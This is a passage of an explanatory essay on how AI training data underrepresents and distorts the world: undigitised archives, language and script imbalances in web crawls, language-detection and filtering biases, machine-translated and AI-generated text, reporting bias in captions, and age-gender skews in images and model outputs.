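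Nobody has a good estimate of how much skill is missing from training data. Sharma's view that most of the knowledge models can't access was never text is plausible but untested. One test would be to compare the work of beginners who have only the best written instructions for a craft with that of apprentices who have a teacher. The gap would surely vary by trade. Programmers' finished work is text, and Common Corpus contains 283 billion tokens of code, while plasterers leave no comparable record. A model can still write fluent instructions for plastering a wall, and a beginner may not notice that the instructions omit the corrections a teacher would make.

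### Archives that nobody has scanned

Waddington writes, "Training data is an archive, and no archive is a neutral repository". People decided what was worth recording, and later decisions about what to digitise, in which languages and from which institutions, narrowed the selection further. Waddington describes those decisions as overwhelmingly Western and Anglophone. A model trained on this archive produces fluent prose that does not show what is missing.

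Only a small share of US government paperwork is preserved and put online. Officials judge only about 3 percent of it important enough to preserve, according to CBS News. In April 2026, the National Archives' *Record Group Explorer* listed the agency's holdings as about 12.2 billion pages of text, of which 462 million, or 3.78 percent, had scans online. If both rates applied to the same paperwork, about one page in 900 would be online. Much of what officials throw away is presumably routine, so the loss is less serious than that figure suggests.

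The 3.78 percent figure covers only text. The National Archives also held 41 million photographs and more than 450 million feet of film as of 8 April 2026. If all the film were standard 35-millimetre sound film, it would run for about nine and a half years without a break.

A model can learn about some of this material indirectly, from books by historians who have read the files, but only what those historians thought worth mentioning. It learns nothing from a file that no historian has opened, even if that file would have changed their account.

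Books have been digitised more fully. *Books are Big AI's Achilles' Heel* (Cohen and Hansen, 2024) reports that well over 100 million books have been published since the invention of the printing press, and that Google has access to over 40 million through its scanning project. These figures suggest that Google has scanned up to about 40 percent of the world's books, though both are rough and may count different editions of one book separately.

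Langlais and colleagues drew on 21 million digitised newspapers from the Library of Congress, nearly three million French issues, 4.3 million German issues, and a European collection with material from over 1,000 newspapers in 23 libraries. These counts don't show what share of newspapers has been digitised, because they leave out the issues that remain on paper.

### What decides which pages get scanned and used

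Copyright has the clearest effect on open collections. For authors outside the United States, Langlais and colleagues generally required that 70 years had passed since the author's death, so the novels of a French writer who died in 1960 would be excluded until 2031. For American authors, they required that 95 years had passed since publication.

The same constraint shapes *Institutional Books*, which Cargnelutti and colleagues built from volumes that Google had digitised at Harvard Library since 2006. They released the 983,004 volumes they identified as public domain. In the full Harvard collection, 89 percent of the volumes with a usable date came out between 1820 and 1920. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that other researchers trained only on English text from before 1913, almost all of it from this collection.

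Cohen and Hansen report that some companies used Books3, a set of books that apparently came from pirate websites, while others sought licences from publishers.

Digitisation also depends on funding. Harvard's volumes are available largely because Google spent millions of dollars scanning books for its own purposes. The National Archives' *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets a target of 750 million pages online by 2030, up from 500 million in 2026. At that pace, putting the remaining 11.5 billion pages of text online would take more than 180 years, even if no new ones arrived.

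The languages of the two open collections reflect which institutions were able and willing to scan. The table shows each language's share of tokens in *Institutional Books* and in the old books and newspapers in Common Corpus. Each subset of those books and newspapers is counted under its main language.

| Language | Institutional Books | Common Corpus, old books and newspapers |
| --- | --- | --- |
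| English | 44% | 54% |
| German | 17% | 9% |
| French | 14% | 23% |
| Italian | 4% | 2% |
| Latin | 3% | 3% |
| Spanish | 2% | 3% |
| Russian | 2% | 0.2% |

English, German and French make up 75 percent of one collection and about 86 percent of the other. Harvard's share of German presumably reflects what an American research library bought in the nineteenth century. The large French share in Common Corpus owes much to France's national library, which lets people download whole collections. The corpus has 11 times as much old French text as old Italian text, though France and Italy have similar populations. The collectors' company is in Paris and the French Ministry of Culture supported the work, which may also have contributed.

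Government publishing has a similar effect on Common Corpus as a whole. The corpus contains more Maltese (3.6 billion tokens) than Arabic (2.7 billion), although only about half a million people speak Maltese. This is probably because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which publishes its laws in it. The corpus also has 78 times as much Latin as Hindi.

These figures don't measure how much print the rest of the world has digitised. Langlais and colleagues say they took heritage texts only from institutions in the United States and the EU, although their list also includes New Zealand's national library. That library's newspapers supply 12.6 billion tokens, compared with 0.3 billion for the corpus's subset of Arabic books. If the collectors had gone to libraries in Cairo or Delhi, they might have found much more Arabic and Hindi text, or they might have found that nobody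 had scanned it.

A scanned page must then go through optical character recognition, software that turns an image into text. Worn type and damaged paper cause mistakes, such as "irom" for "from". Langlais and colleagues ran a checking tool on a passage from a French newspaper of January 1793, and it failed to recognise 41 percent of the seven-word sequences as French. The national library had estimated that 85 percent of the words in the whole document were valid.

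Harvard's scans are mostly cleaner, averaging about 88 out of 100 on two measures. But one of the measures supports only 80 languages, and Cargnelutti and colleagues detected 379 in the collection, so a low score may sometimes mean that the language is unsupported. Rare languages also provide little text for building better tools. When Lowry-Duda and colleagues trained small language models to help clean the text, they wanted 30 books in each of 250 languages, but only 82 languages had that many.

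Software can repair some of the errors. The correction model that Langlais and colleagues built usually stays close to the original, but it may rewrite badly damaged pages instead of restoring them. Filters can then remove text that has been digitised. Lowry-Duda and colleagues point out that a developer who kept only English, as many do with web text, would discard half of the Harvard collection.

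Even a clean, open scan may never reach a corpus built from the web. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the thousand largest web domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2 percent of the pages overlapped. Even where the two drew on the same collections, the content could differ, because web crawlers mostly picked up ordinary web pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers, while Common Corpus focused on the PDFs.

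## Which languages and countries training data comes from

English was the main language of 40.6 percent of the web pages that Common Crawl archived in late July 2026, compared with 1.3 percent for Turkish and about 0.7 percent each for Persian and Arabic (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, 2026). The English share seems to be falling, since the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) gave it as 45 percent a year earlier. Russian and German had the next largest shares in the World Bank's figures, at about 6 percent each.

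### Pages per speaker

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of pages in a slightly earlier crawl with its share of the world's speakers. The last column of the table divides the share of pages by the share of speakers, so a language scores 1 if the two are equal.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages ÷ speakers |
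| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.73 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.56 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.28 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.10 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.16 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

Common Crawl has about 13 times as many pages per English speaker as per Arabic speaker (the English score divided by the Arabic one). The July 2026 page shares would raise the ratio to nearly 14. The gap for Hindi is much larger, about 85-fold by Dennison's figures in Aeon.

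Japanese and German have over 50 percent more pages per speaker than English, probably because most of their speakers live in rich countries where nearly everyone is online. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* notes that languages of poorer countries are scarce on the web even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Chinese has few pages per speaker for a language whose speakers are mostly online, perhaps partly because people in China do much of their writing inside apps such as WeChat, which web crawlers cannot access.

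These ratios depend on who counts as a speaker. According to the World Bank, English has 1.5 billion speakers, but only 390 million speak it as a first language. If only first-language speakers counted, English's ratio would be almost 9. The broader count seems fairer, since an engineer in Pune who grew up speaking Hindi may well write her blog in English. Because some Hindi speakers write in English, the shortage of Hindi pages also overstates the shortage of pages by Indians.

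The dominance of English also varies by type of material. The World Bank cites estimates that nearly 98 percent of scientific papers are in English, but only 21 percent of YouTube videos. Hindi accounts for 7.6 percent of the videos, the same as its share of the world's speakers, and Arabic for 3.2 percent. The YouTube estimate dates from 2022 and counts videos regardless of length. It suggests that many people whose languages are rare in web text leave a digital record in speech. A text-only model can learn from that record only if someone transcribes it.

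### What the counts measure

Counting websites, pages or tokens gives different shares for each language. W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys websites, found English on 49.7 percent of the sites whose language it could identify at the end of June. Counting sites gives a plumber's one-page site the same weight as an encyclopedia with millions of articles. Counting pages corrects this, but it still gives a three-line notice the same weight as a novel.

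Some pages contain several languages, but Common Crawl's published language shares count only the main language of each page. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used all the languages Common Crawl detected. They estimate that in August 2026, 36 percent of pages with a reasonable amount of text were only in English and another 25 percent combined English with another language. English therefore appeared on about 61 percent of these pages, although on some it may have been little more than a menu or a copyright notice.

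OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, gives a much lower figure. Its *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) reports that English makes up 22 percent of the pages on the million most visited websites, once a detector properly accounts for sites with several language versions. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) reports that such sites make up 15 percent of the whole web and 33.7 percent of the top million, where a multilingual site has seven languages on average. OBDILCI argues that earlier methods were strongly biased towards English. It may be right about the web, but if a crawler downloads only the English version of a hotel's seven-language site, a model trained on the archive can learn only from the English.

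Token counts matter most for training because the pretraining loss is averaged over tokens, and by that measure English is further ahead. FineWeb has over 15 trillion tokens of English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts FineWeb-2, its companion for other languages, at over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. At 1.25 tokens per word, English would make up about 80 percent of the combined total. Other languages often need more tokens per word, but even at 2.5, English would make up two-thirds. The comparison is rough, partly because FineWeb-2 stops a year earlier.

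Publicly shared datasets are also skewed towards English. Wilson and colleagues examined the datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish data and models. Of the data volume with a language label, 57 percent was in English-only datasets and another 30 percent was in multilingual datasets that include English. Chinese-only datasets made up 1 percent, whereas 5.6 percent of Common Crawl pages are in Chinese. The labels named 7,934 languages, but 96 percent of them appeared only in multilingual datasets, typically in just a few. Only about one dataset in ten had a language label, and the datasets on the platform have not necessarily been used to train models.

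### Scripts and tokens

Token counts are also flawed, because the number of tokens in a text depends on its script. The software that splits text into tokens has single tokens for common English words, but it breaks unfamiliar characters into the bytes that computers use to store them. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, gives the example of Adlam, a script that two Guinean teenagers invented in the 1980s to write Fulani. An Adlam text takes roughly 20 times as many tokens as an English text with the same content. A corpus with many Adlam tokens could therefore contain very little information in Adlam.

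Fukui measured tokens per character in 45 scripts, using translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Bible, and found a 31.7-fold difference between the most and least efficient scripts. Counting per character makes some scripts look less efficient than they are. A Chinese character can stand for a whole word, so it may need more tokens than a letter even when the whole text needs no more than a translation in an alphabetic script.

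The same study rated 300 writing systems on seven kinds of digital support, including tokens, web text, keyboards, machine translation and a place in Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number. Only 29 had full support, but 142 of the 300 are no longer in use and don't need tools such as phone keyboards. Fukui also reports that 60 of the 158 living scripts lack complete support. That would leave 98 with complete support, not 29, so the two figures must rest on different standards.

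A language may be better supported than one of its scripts. Fukui found no usable Wikipedia paragraphs in the Javanese script, for example, but most people who write Javanese today use the Latin alphabet.

Fukui traces the inequality to empires, arguing that conquest reduced the number of people who used a script, so less text in it reached the web and the makers of tokenizers had less to work with. Once the analysis accounted for speaker numbers and web text, imperial intervention had no detectable effect on token efficiency (p = 0.39). This would be expected if the effect ran entirely through those two factors, but also if there were no effect at all. Evidence of an indirect effect would distinguish between these possibilities, but the confidence interval for that effect "grazes zero", so Fukui calls the result "suggestive rather than confirmatory". The sample of 45 scripts is also small,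 and it leaves out scripts too obscure to have a translation of either text.

### Mistakes in identifying languages

All these language shares rely on software that predicts each page's language. Common Crawl uses a detector called CLD2, which recognises 160 of the world's nearly 7,400 languages. Pages in the other 7,200 or so are either labelled unknown or mistaken for another language.

Detectors also misidentify languages they cover. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) lists examples from the web. A detector labelled an English reference to an article about Nigerian state names as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. A list of French ratings for holiday accommodation was labelled as Maltese, and a French blog in aLtErNaTiNg capitals was labelled as no language.

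Language-detection errors matter most for languages with few web pages. The October 2026 Common Crawl archive has 2.16 billion pages. If about 40 percent are in English and a detector labels one English page in 100,000 as Dagbani, it would produce nearly 9,000 false Dagbani pages. If the archive contained 1,000 real Dagbani pages and the detector found them all, about 90 percent of the "Dagbani" corpus would be English. Adding 9,000 mislabelled pages to the English corpus would make no visible difference to it.

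In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 80 volunteers to label web text in 109 languages line by line. They then tested eight language detectors on this collection and five others, and none did well on every kind of text. Older tests had overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages, partly because they used clean material such as professional translations.

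For many small languages, scripture is nearly all the text that developers have for training a language detector, so the detector may miss the language in everyday writing. One widely used detector, GlotLID, tends to favour religious text when it sorts web pages. A developer who uses it to collect text in a small language could therefore end up with a corpus that is more religious than the language's web pages as a whole.

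The benchmark leaves out text that every existing detector missed, a gap its makers acknowledge. Searching random web pages for a language such as Hausa would have been impractical, so the team gave volunteers pages that detectors had already assigned to their language. Labels conflicted on about 3 percent of the lines that more than one person labelled, and over half of those conflicts were between kinds of Arabic, such as Egyptian and Modern Standard.

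### Persian, which has text but lacks labels

Mortazavi and colleagues think it is misleading to call Persian a low-resource language, meaning one with little usable digital data, as researchers often do. In the July 2026 crawl, Persian was among the top 20 languages and had slightly more pages than Arabic, which has far more speakers. One Persian corpus, Matina, contains 72.9 billion tokens after duplicates are removed, 27 times as many as all the Arabic in Common Corpus. Another holds nearly 20 million blog posts, and a literary collection runs from the ninth century to the twenty-first.

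According to Mortazavi and colleagues, Persian is short of annotation, the labels and judgements that people add to text so that developers can train or test a model on a particular task. The shortage is uneven. Persian has plenty of labelled data for grammar and for picking out names in the news, but little for specialist fields, for varieties outside standard Iranian Persian, or for people's preferences between answers, which developers need for post-training. Downloading another 10 billion words of Persian news would fill none of these gaps. The raw text also contains few medical notes, contracts or private conversations.

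Persian shows that a language can be neglected in ways other than a lack of text. But it is a national language with a long written tradition, so its case is not evidence that a lack of text is rare. Using a crawl from November 2023 and several other sources, *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* classifies 27 percent of the world's languages as "Invisible Giants", with strong communities of speakers but almost no digital presence. The word "Giants" exaggerates the size of many of them, because a language qualifies if its vitality, which combines speaker numbers with how well parents pass the language on, is above the median, and nearly half of all languages have only about 2,300 speakers on average.

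### Where a text comes from and what it is about

An English blog post about Lima by an American tourist comes from the United States, but its subject is Peru. Most statistics on training data cover only language, because a program can identify a page's language from the text alone.

Common Crawl estimates where pages come from by looking at the endings of their web addresses, such as .pe for Peru. In the 2026 crawls up to March, European endings accounted for 29.7 percent of pages, Asian ones for 8.9 percent and South American ones for 3.0 percent. Africa, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live, had 0.6 percent, up from 0.5 percent in 2020.

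These figures are incomplete because 45 percent of pages have addresses in .com or .net, which anyone can use. That explains why North America appears to supply only 1.6 percent of the pages. Counting every .com page as American would make the United States dominate the archive, but W3Techs finds that nearly a third of .com websites are in languages other than English. Among pages whose address endings do indicate a continent, 66 percent are from Europe and 1.3 percent are from Africa. Even these endings can mislead, since technology companies everywhere use .io, which belongs to the British Indian Ocean Territory. Researchers can identify a page's country more reliably when they know where its publisher is based. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* used this approach to find 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora.

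Studies of image captions give some of the clearest figures on which places a dataset is about. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched the captions and accompanying text of five image datasets for names of countries, nationalities, capitals and some other cities. The table shows the leading country in each dataset and its share of the captions that they could assign to one country.

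| Dataset | Source of captions | Leading country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RedCaps | Reddit | United States, 21.2% |
| COYO-700M | Common Crawl | United States, 16.3% |
| WIT (English) | Wikipedia | United States, 14.6% |
| DataComp1B | Common Crawl | United States, 13.6% |
| CC12M | Descriptions in web pages | Iceland, 10.2% |

Iceland ranked just above the United States in CC12M, perhaps because so many photographers go there. Across the five datasets, Europe, North America and Oceania together had 61 to 77 percent of the assigned captions. A country's share of captions correlated strongly with its share of the world economy (0.78 on average) and less strongly with its population.

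The country named in a caption may not be where the photographer lives or where the picture was taken. An "Italian sofa" may be in a Toronto showroom. Captions without a place name are not counted, and people probably name a place less often when it seems ordinary to them. Someone in Ohio is more likely to write "our new kitchen" than "a kitchen in the United States". The United States could therefore account for a larger share of the pictures than of the captions that name a country.

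The places that captions mention vary with the language of the captions. In a separate sample from Wikipedia, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the American share was 20.0 percent in English but 8.5 percent across French, German, Spanish and Japanese. Similarly, *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions overrepresent the United States, Britain and Canada, while Japanese captions mention Japan most. Adding languages therefore widens the range of places, but only up to a point. In the four-language Wikipedia sample, the world's ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5 percent of the assigned captions. Three of the four languages are also those of rich countries, so a sample in Swahili, Bengali and Quechua might give quite different results.

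### What quality filters remove

Developers discard much of what Common Crawl collects, and what they keep can be more skewed than the archive. A typical quality filter is a classifier, a program that learns to tell two groups of texts apart. Developers train it on writing they regard as good, often from Wikipedia, and on random web pages. The classifier then scores every page by its resemblance to the good examples, and developers drop pages that score below some threshold. A well-informed post in dialect may score badly because few encyclopedia articles are written in dialect.

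*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Small languages face a further obstacle because some filters drop text that a reference model predicts poorly, and that model may have been trained on little text in the language. If most of that text were scripture, the model would predict an ordinary chat about the price of onions poorly, and the filter could drop it.

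In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to measure how much African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, appears in 12 mostly English corpora. It made up 0.18 percent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which applies relatively little filtering. The share was about 0.03 percent in FineWeb and about 30 times lower, at 0.0009 percent, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only FineWeb's educational pages.

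Their figures for C4, an older corpus built from Common Crawl, show the effect of a single filter. C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and the number that the classifier flagged as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604. The filter therefore removed 37 percent of the flagged documents but only about 8 percent of all documents.

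The classifier's flags are unreliable, however. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of African American Language in only 45 percent of the texts flagged with the lowest confidence, and in 23 percent of those flagged with the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the text that the word list removed may therefore have been no loss, and these corpora probably contain even less of the dialect than the percentages suggest.

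Restoring all the removed text would not help much either. Deas and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 might be unsuitable for a model to imitate and might reinforce harmful stereotypes. Hip hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech, were also common. Most of the 16 filters the researchers tested were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American Language, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

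*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested the claim that filtering protects users from harmful text. A quality classifier trained on 50,000 good documents and 50,000 random ones let most of the harmful content through. Filters that targeted harm directly varied widely in how much text they removed, and they systematically penalised certain groups of people.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, may push filters in the same direction, because developers often judge a filter by whether models trained on the filtered text score better on them. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries, and American forms made up 62 to 94 percent of the matches. Developers who tune a filter on such tests have little incentive to keep text that follows other conventions, although nobody has shown how much this affects real corpora.

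### Blocked crawlers and machine translation

Some websites keep crawlers out, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists the parts of the site crawlers should not visit. Common Crawl obeys these files, so a publisher can keep its site out of later archives by adding two lines. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, found that restrictions added in about a year had fully closed off at least 5 percent of the text in the C4 corpus, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

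Blocking probably affects quality more than the balance of languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that more sources are withdrawing permission, especially the better and more popular ones. Many of these are presumably large English-language publishers, whose departure would slightly reduce the English share. They may also sell their archives directly to AI companies, which would keep the text in the biggest models' training data but not in open corpora. A small language can lose much more from a single decision. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues mention JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' publications in some 300 languages, which researchers are no longer allowed to use. For some of those languages, few other translated texts exist.

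Machine translation has the opposite effect, since it adds pages in languages that have few. A site owner can use software to translate an English article about losing weight or choosing a mattress into 30 other languages for almost nothing, and each version can carry advertisements. These extra pages hardly matter in German, which has hundreds of millions of others, but in a language with a few thousand pages written by people, they can become the majority.

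*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson and colleagues, 2024) examined 6.4 billion sentences, across 90 languages, that each had a translation elsewhere on the web. About 57 percent appeared in three or more languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations tended to be, which suggests that software had produced them. The figure covers only sentences with translations, so it does not mean that 57 percent of the whole web is machine-translated. But the researchers concluded that machine-translated text makes up a large part of the web in some smaller languages.

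Machine translation can raise a language's share of a corpus without adding anything from its speakers. A mattress guide machine-translated into Wolof may teach a model some Wolof vocabulary, along with translation errors, but nothing about Senegal.

### AI-generated text by language

Text from language models is spreading fastest in English. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives between January 2019 and August 2026 and ran AI-text detectors on them. They corrected the results for detector errors, using error rates estimated from texts of known origin and from pages older than ChatGPT. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages with enough text to judge contained text that AI had written or edited.

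AI had written or edited 32.8 percent of pages only in English, 20.2 percent of pages combining English with another language, and 17.0 percent of pages with no English. Since January 2025, the share had risen by 10.8 percentage points a year on English-only pages and by 4.8 points on pages without English. Differences in page length, type of web address and how well connected the sites were explained little of the gap. Because the percentages include pages that AI only edited, they do not mean that AI wrote a third of the English web.

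If a developer could remove every page with AI text, English-only pages would fall from 36 percent of the total to about 32 percent, and pages without English would rise from 37 percent to about 40 percent. The mix of sites would also change, because 29.5 percent of .com pages contained AI text, compared with about 6 percent of pages on American government and university addresses.

A developer's detector might work much better in English than in other languages. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors, but ran one only on pages containing English because it had caught just 15 percent of the AI text in a test with other languages. A developer who relied on that detector would remove a lot of the AI text in English but leave most of it in other languages. The 17.0 percent figure is also an average over every language except English, and large languages such as Russian and German dominate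 it, so the share in a language with only a few thousand pages could be much higher or lower.

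## How the digital record misdescribes the world it covers

A corpus can contain plenty of material about a place and still give a false picture of it, because people choose what to write about and photograph. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe". In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme called this problem *reporting bias*, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about or depict them. As with uneven coverage, collecting more text of the same kind does not close the gap.

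### Facts too obvious to mention

The colours of everyday objects are a convenient test because most people agree on them. Hardly anyone bothers to write that a banana is yellow, so "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". A model that learned colours only from neighbouring words would predict that bananas are usually green.

Early language models made mistakes of this kind. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that their answers about colours followed the text more closely than human perception. The models did worst on objects that come in only one colour, where they exaggerated the text's bias by about 5 percent on average. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM named typical colours better and came closer to human judgements. A large corpus probably includes some statements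 of the obvious, in picture books or articles about fruit, and a large model may make better use of these rare passages. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to biases that come from which words appear near each other.

Reporting bias has been harder to overcome in *vision-language models*, which learn from images paired with text. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium will probably write "at the game today!" and probably won't count the people in it. Kamath and colleagues expected captions to leave out where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what happens before or after the picture, and what is absent. They searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, for phrases such as "right of", then read samples of the matches to see how many described the picture. About 0.1 percent of the captions described positions, whereas the word "black" appeared in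 3.2 percent.

They then tested models on picture questions that people answer almost perfectly. The table compares a version of OpenCLIP, a family of models trained only on LAION, with OpenAI's o1, whose training data is secret.

| Skill | LAION captions that use it | OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) | o1 | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions | 0.1% | 26% | 98% | 25% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 60% | 88% | 11% |
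| Before and after | 0.2% | 59% | 97% | 50% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 13% | 65% | 25% |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it tended to ignore the word "not". Each question offered four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red". Three of the four named something true of the cup, so they were wrong answers, and a model that ignores "not" will usually pick one of them.

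Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size and in how much data they had seen. Larger versions were no better at recognising where things are or what happens before and after, and only very slightly better at negation. Counting improved, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help overall, which suggests that people leave the same things out of captions in many languages.

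The paper's title still claims more than these results support. They show that one family of models gained little from more captions of the same kind. The high scores of o1 could come from scale, data that OpenAI collected deliberately, or a different training method. Some researchers blame OpenCLIP's training method, which rewards a model for matching images to captions and may make that task too easy. The closed models in the test date from 2024, so newer ones may have narrowed the remaining gap in negation.

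A second experiment gives better evidence that the captions are part of the cause, by showing that people can easily supply the missing information but seldom do unless asked. Kamath and colleagues paid people to describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions from an older dataset, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after the moment shown. When the instructions asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

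It is less certain that such captions would make models much better. Extra training on about 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, raised one model's counting score from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent. The difference between the two results is about 19 questions out of 507. Using a model to write the captions can also introduce errors. GPT-4's captions for one dataset often got counts and positions wrong.

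### Touch, smell and movement

People also leave things out of text because they lack the words. Trott writes in *Language models and the ineffable* that English speakers agree less on what to call a smell than on what to call something they see. Speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Southeast Asia, agree equally on both. Some of what a mostly English corpus lacks about smell may therefore be missing because of English itself, and text in other languages could partly fill the gap.

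Psychologists measure what people associate with a word by asking them to rate, for example, how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their arms. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put the same questions to four models and compared the answers with published human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people best on qualities such as how pleasant or exciting something is, less well on the senses, and worst on movement.

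Of the four models, GPT-4 came closest to matching people. It agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another on all seven non-sensory qualities and on four of the six senses, counting the inner sense of one's own body, but on only two of the five kinds of movement. It fell furthest short on hearing. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini fell short on every sense and every kind of movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results for movement were weaker either because people describe movements less often, which would be another case of reporting bias, or because understanding movement depends more on having a body.

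Training on images may help, but the evidence conflicts. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images, improved on their text-only predecessors most in qualities related to sight. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take this as evidence that vision adds something to language. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that models trained on images were no better than others at rating how visual a word is.

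A model that rates words poorly may still have the information it needs. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on a separate set (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*). They measured how closely the model and people agreed on which words were similar in sensation and movement. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58. Ratings of the training words could hardly have taught the model what hundreds of other things feel like, so it had probably learned much of this already and needed practice using the scale. Taste and smell improved least, perhaps because people rate most words near zero on both.

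Newer models show a similar split between what they can rate and what they mention unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models rated nouns on qualities such as colour, touch and emotion, the best model's correlation with people was 0.76, against about 0.89 between groups of people. The researchers also asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into kinds, such as emotions and word associations, and compared how often people and models gave each kind for each word. The best correlation on this task was 0.37, against about 0.97 between groups of people.

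The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models gave better ratings, but their lists were no more like people's. The models' lists may reflect what people tend to write down, although post-training could also discourage a model from answering as if it had feelings. In this experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, but a second experiment with different words found a similar gap.

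These tests probably understate what text leaves out. As Trott points out, a test for a text-only model can only cover things that someone has put into words. A model could correctly rate how strongly people associate coffee with smell and still be unable to help someone tell two coffees apart.

### Women's ages in pictures and text

Photographs avoid some of the limits of words, but people still choose whom to photograph and which pictures to publish. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on all five.

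The largest part of the study used 657,035 Google images of people in 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three people judged the gender and age group of each face. Make-up, filters or the judges' stereotypes might have made women look younger than they were, so Guilbeault and colleagues also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. The judges also showed no gender bias when they estimated ages the researchers already knew.

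The celebrity pictures may accurately record the people in them. If film studios hire younger women and older men, IMDb will show that. But a model that learned about men and women in general from such pictures would get their ages wrong.

Text links women with youth too. Guilbeault and colleagues examined nine language models, several of them older systems that represent each word by the words that appear near it. They measured how closely each social category was associated with men or women, and with youth or age. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation between male and older associations was 0.87, and the other eight models showed the same pattern. These associations cannot be converted into years of age, and some may arise because people call grown women "girls".

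Online pictures can also affect what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, one group searched Google for images of occupations, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. When people in the first group chose a picture of a woman, they estimated the average age of workers in that occupation as 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and when they chose a picture of a man, they estimated it as 0.64 years higher. Because participants picked their own images, some of this difference may reflect beliefs they already had.

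Guilbeault and colleagues then used ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini, in June 2024) to write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, most of them for applicants with one of 32 names. They had matched the male and female names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. Within the same occupation, ChatGPT made women 1.6 years younger than men on average, with 1.3 years less since graduation and 0.9 years less experience. These differences partly overlap, since a younger applicant will normally have graduated later and worked for less time.

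ChatGPT also scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and age helped men more than women, but only by 0.04 points per year, or less than one point over 20 years. Young women scored higher than young men. The study does not show whether ChatGPT's assumptions came from pretraining or post-training.

### Checking the record against the census

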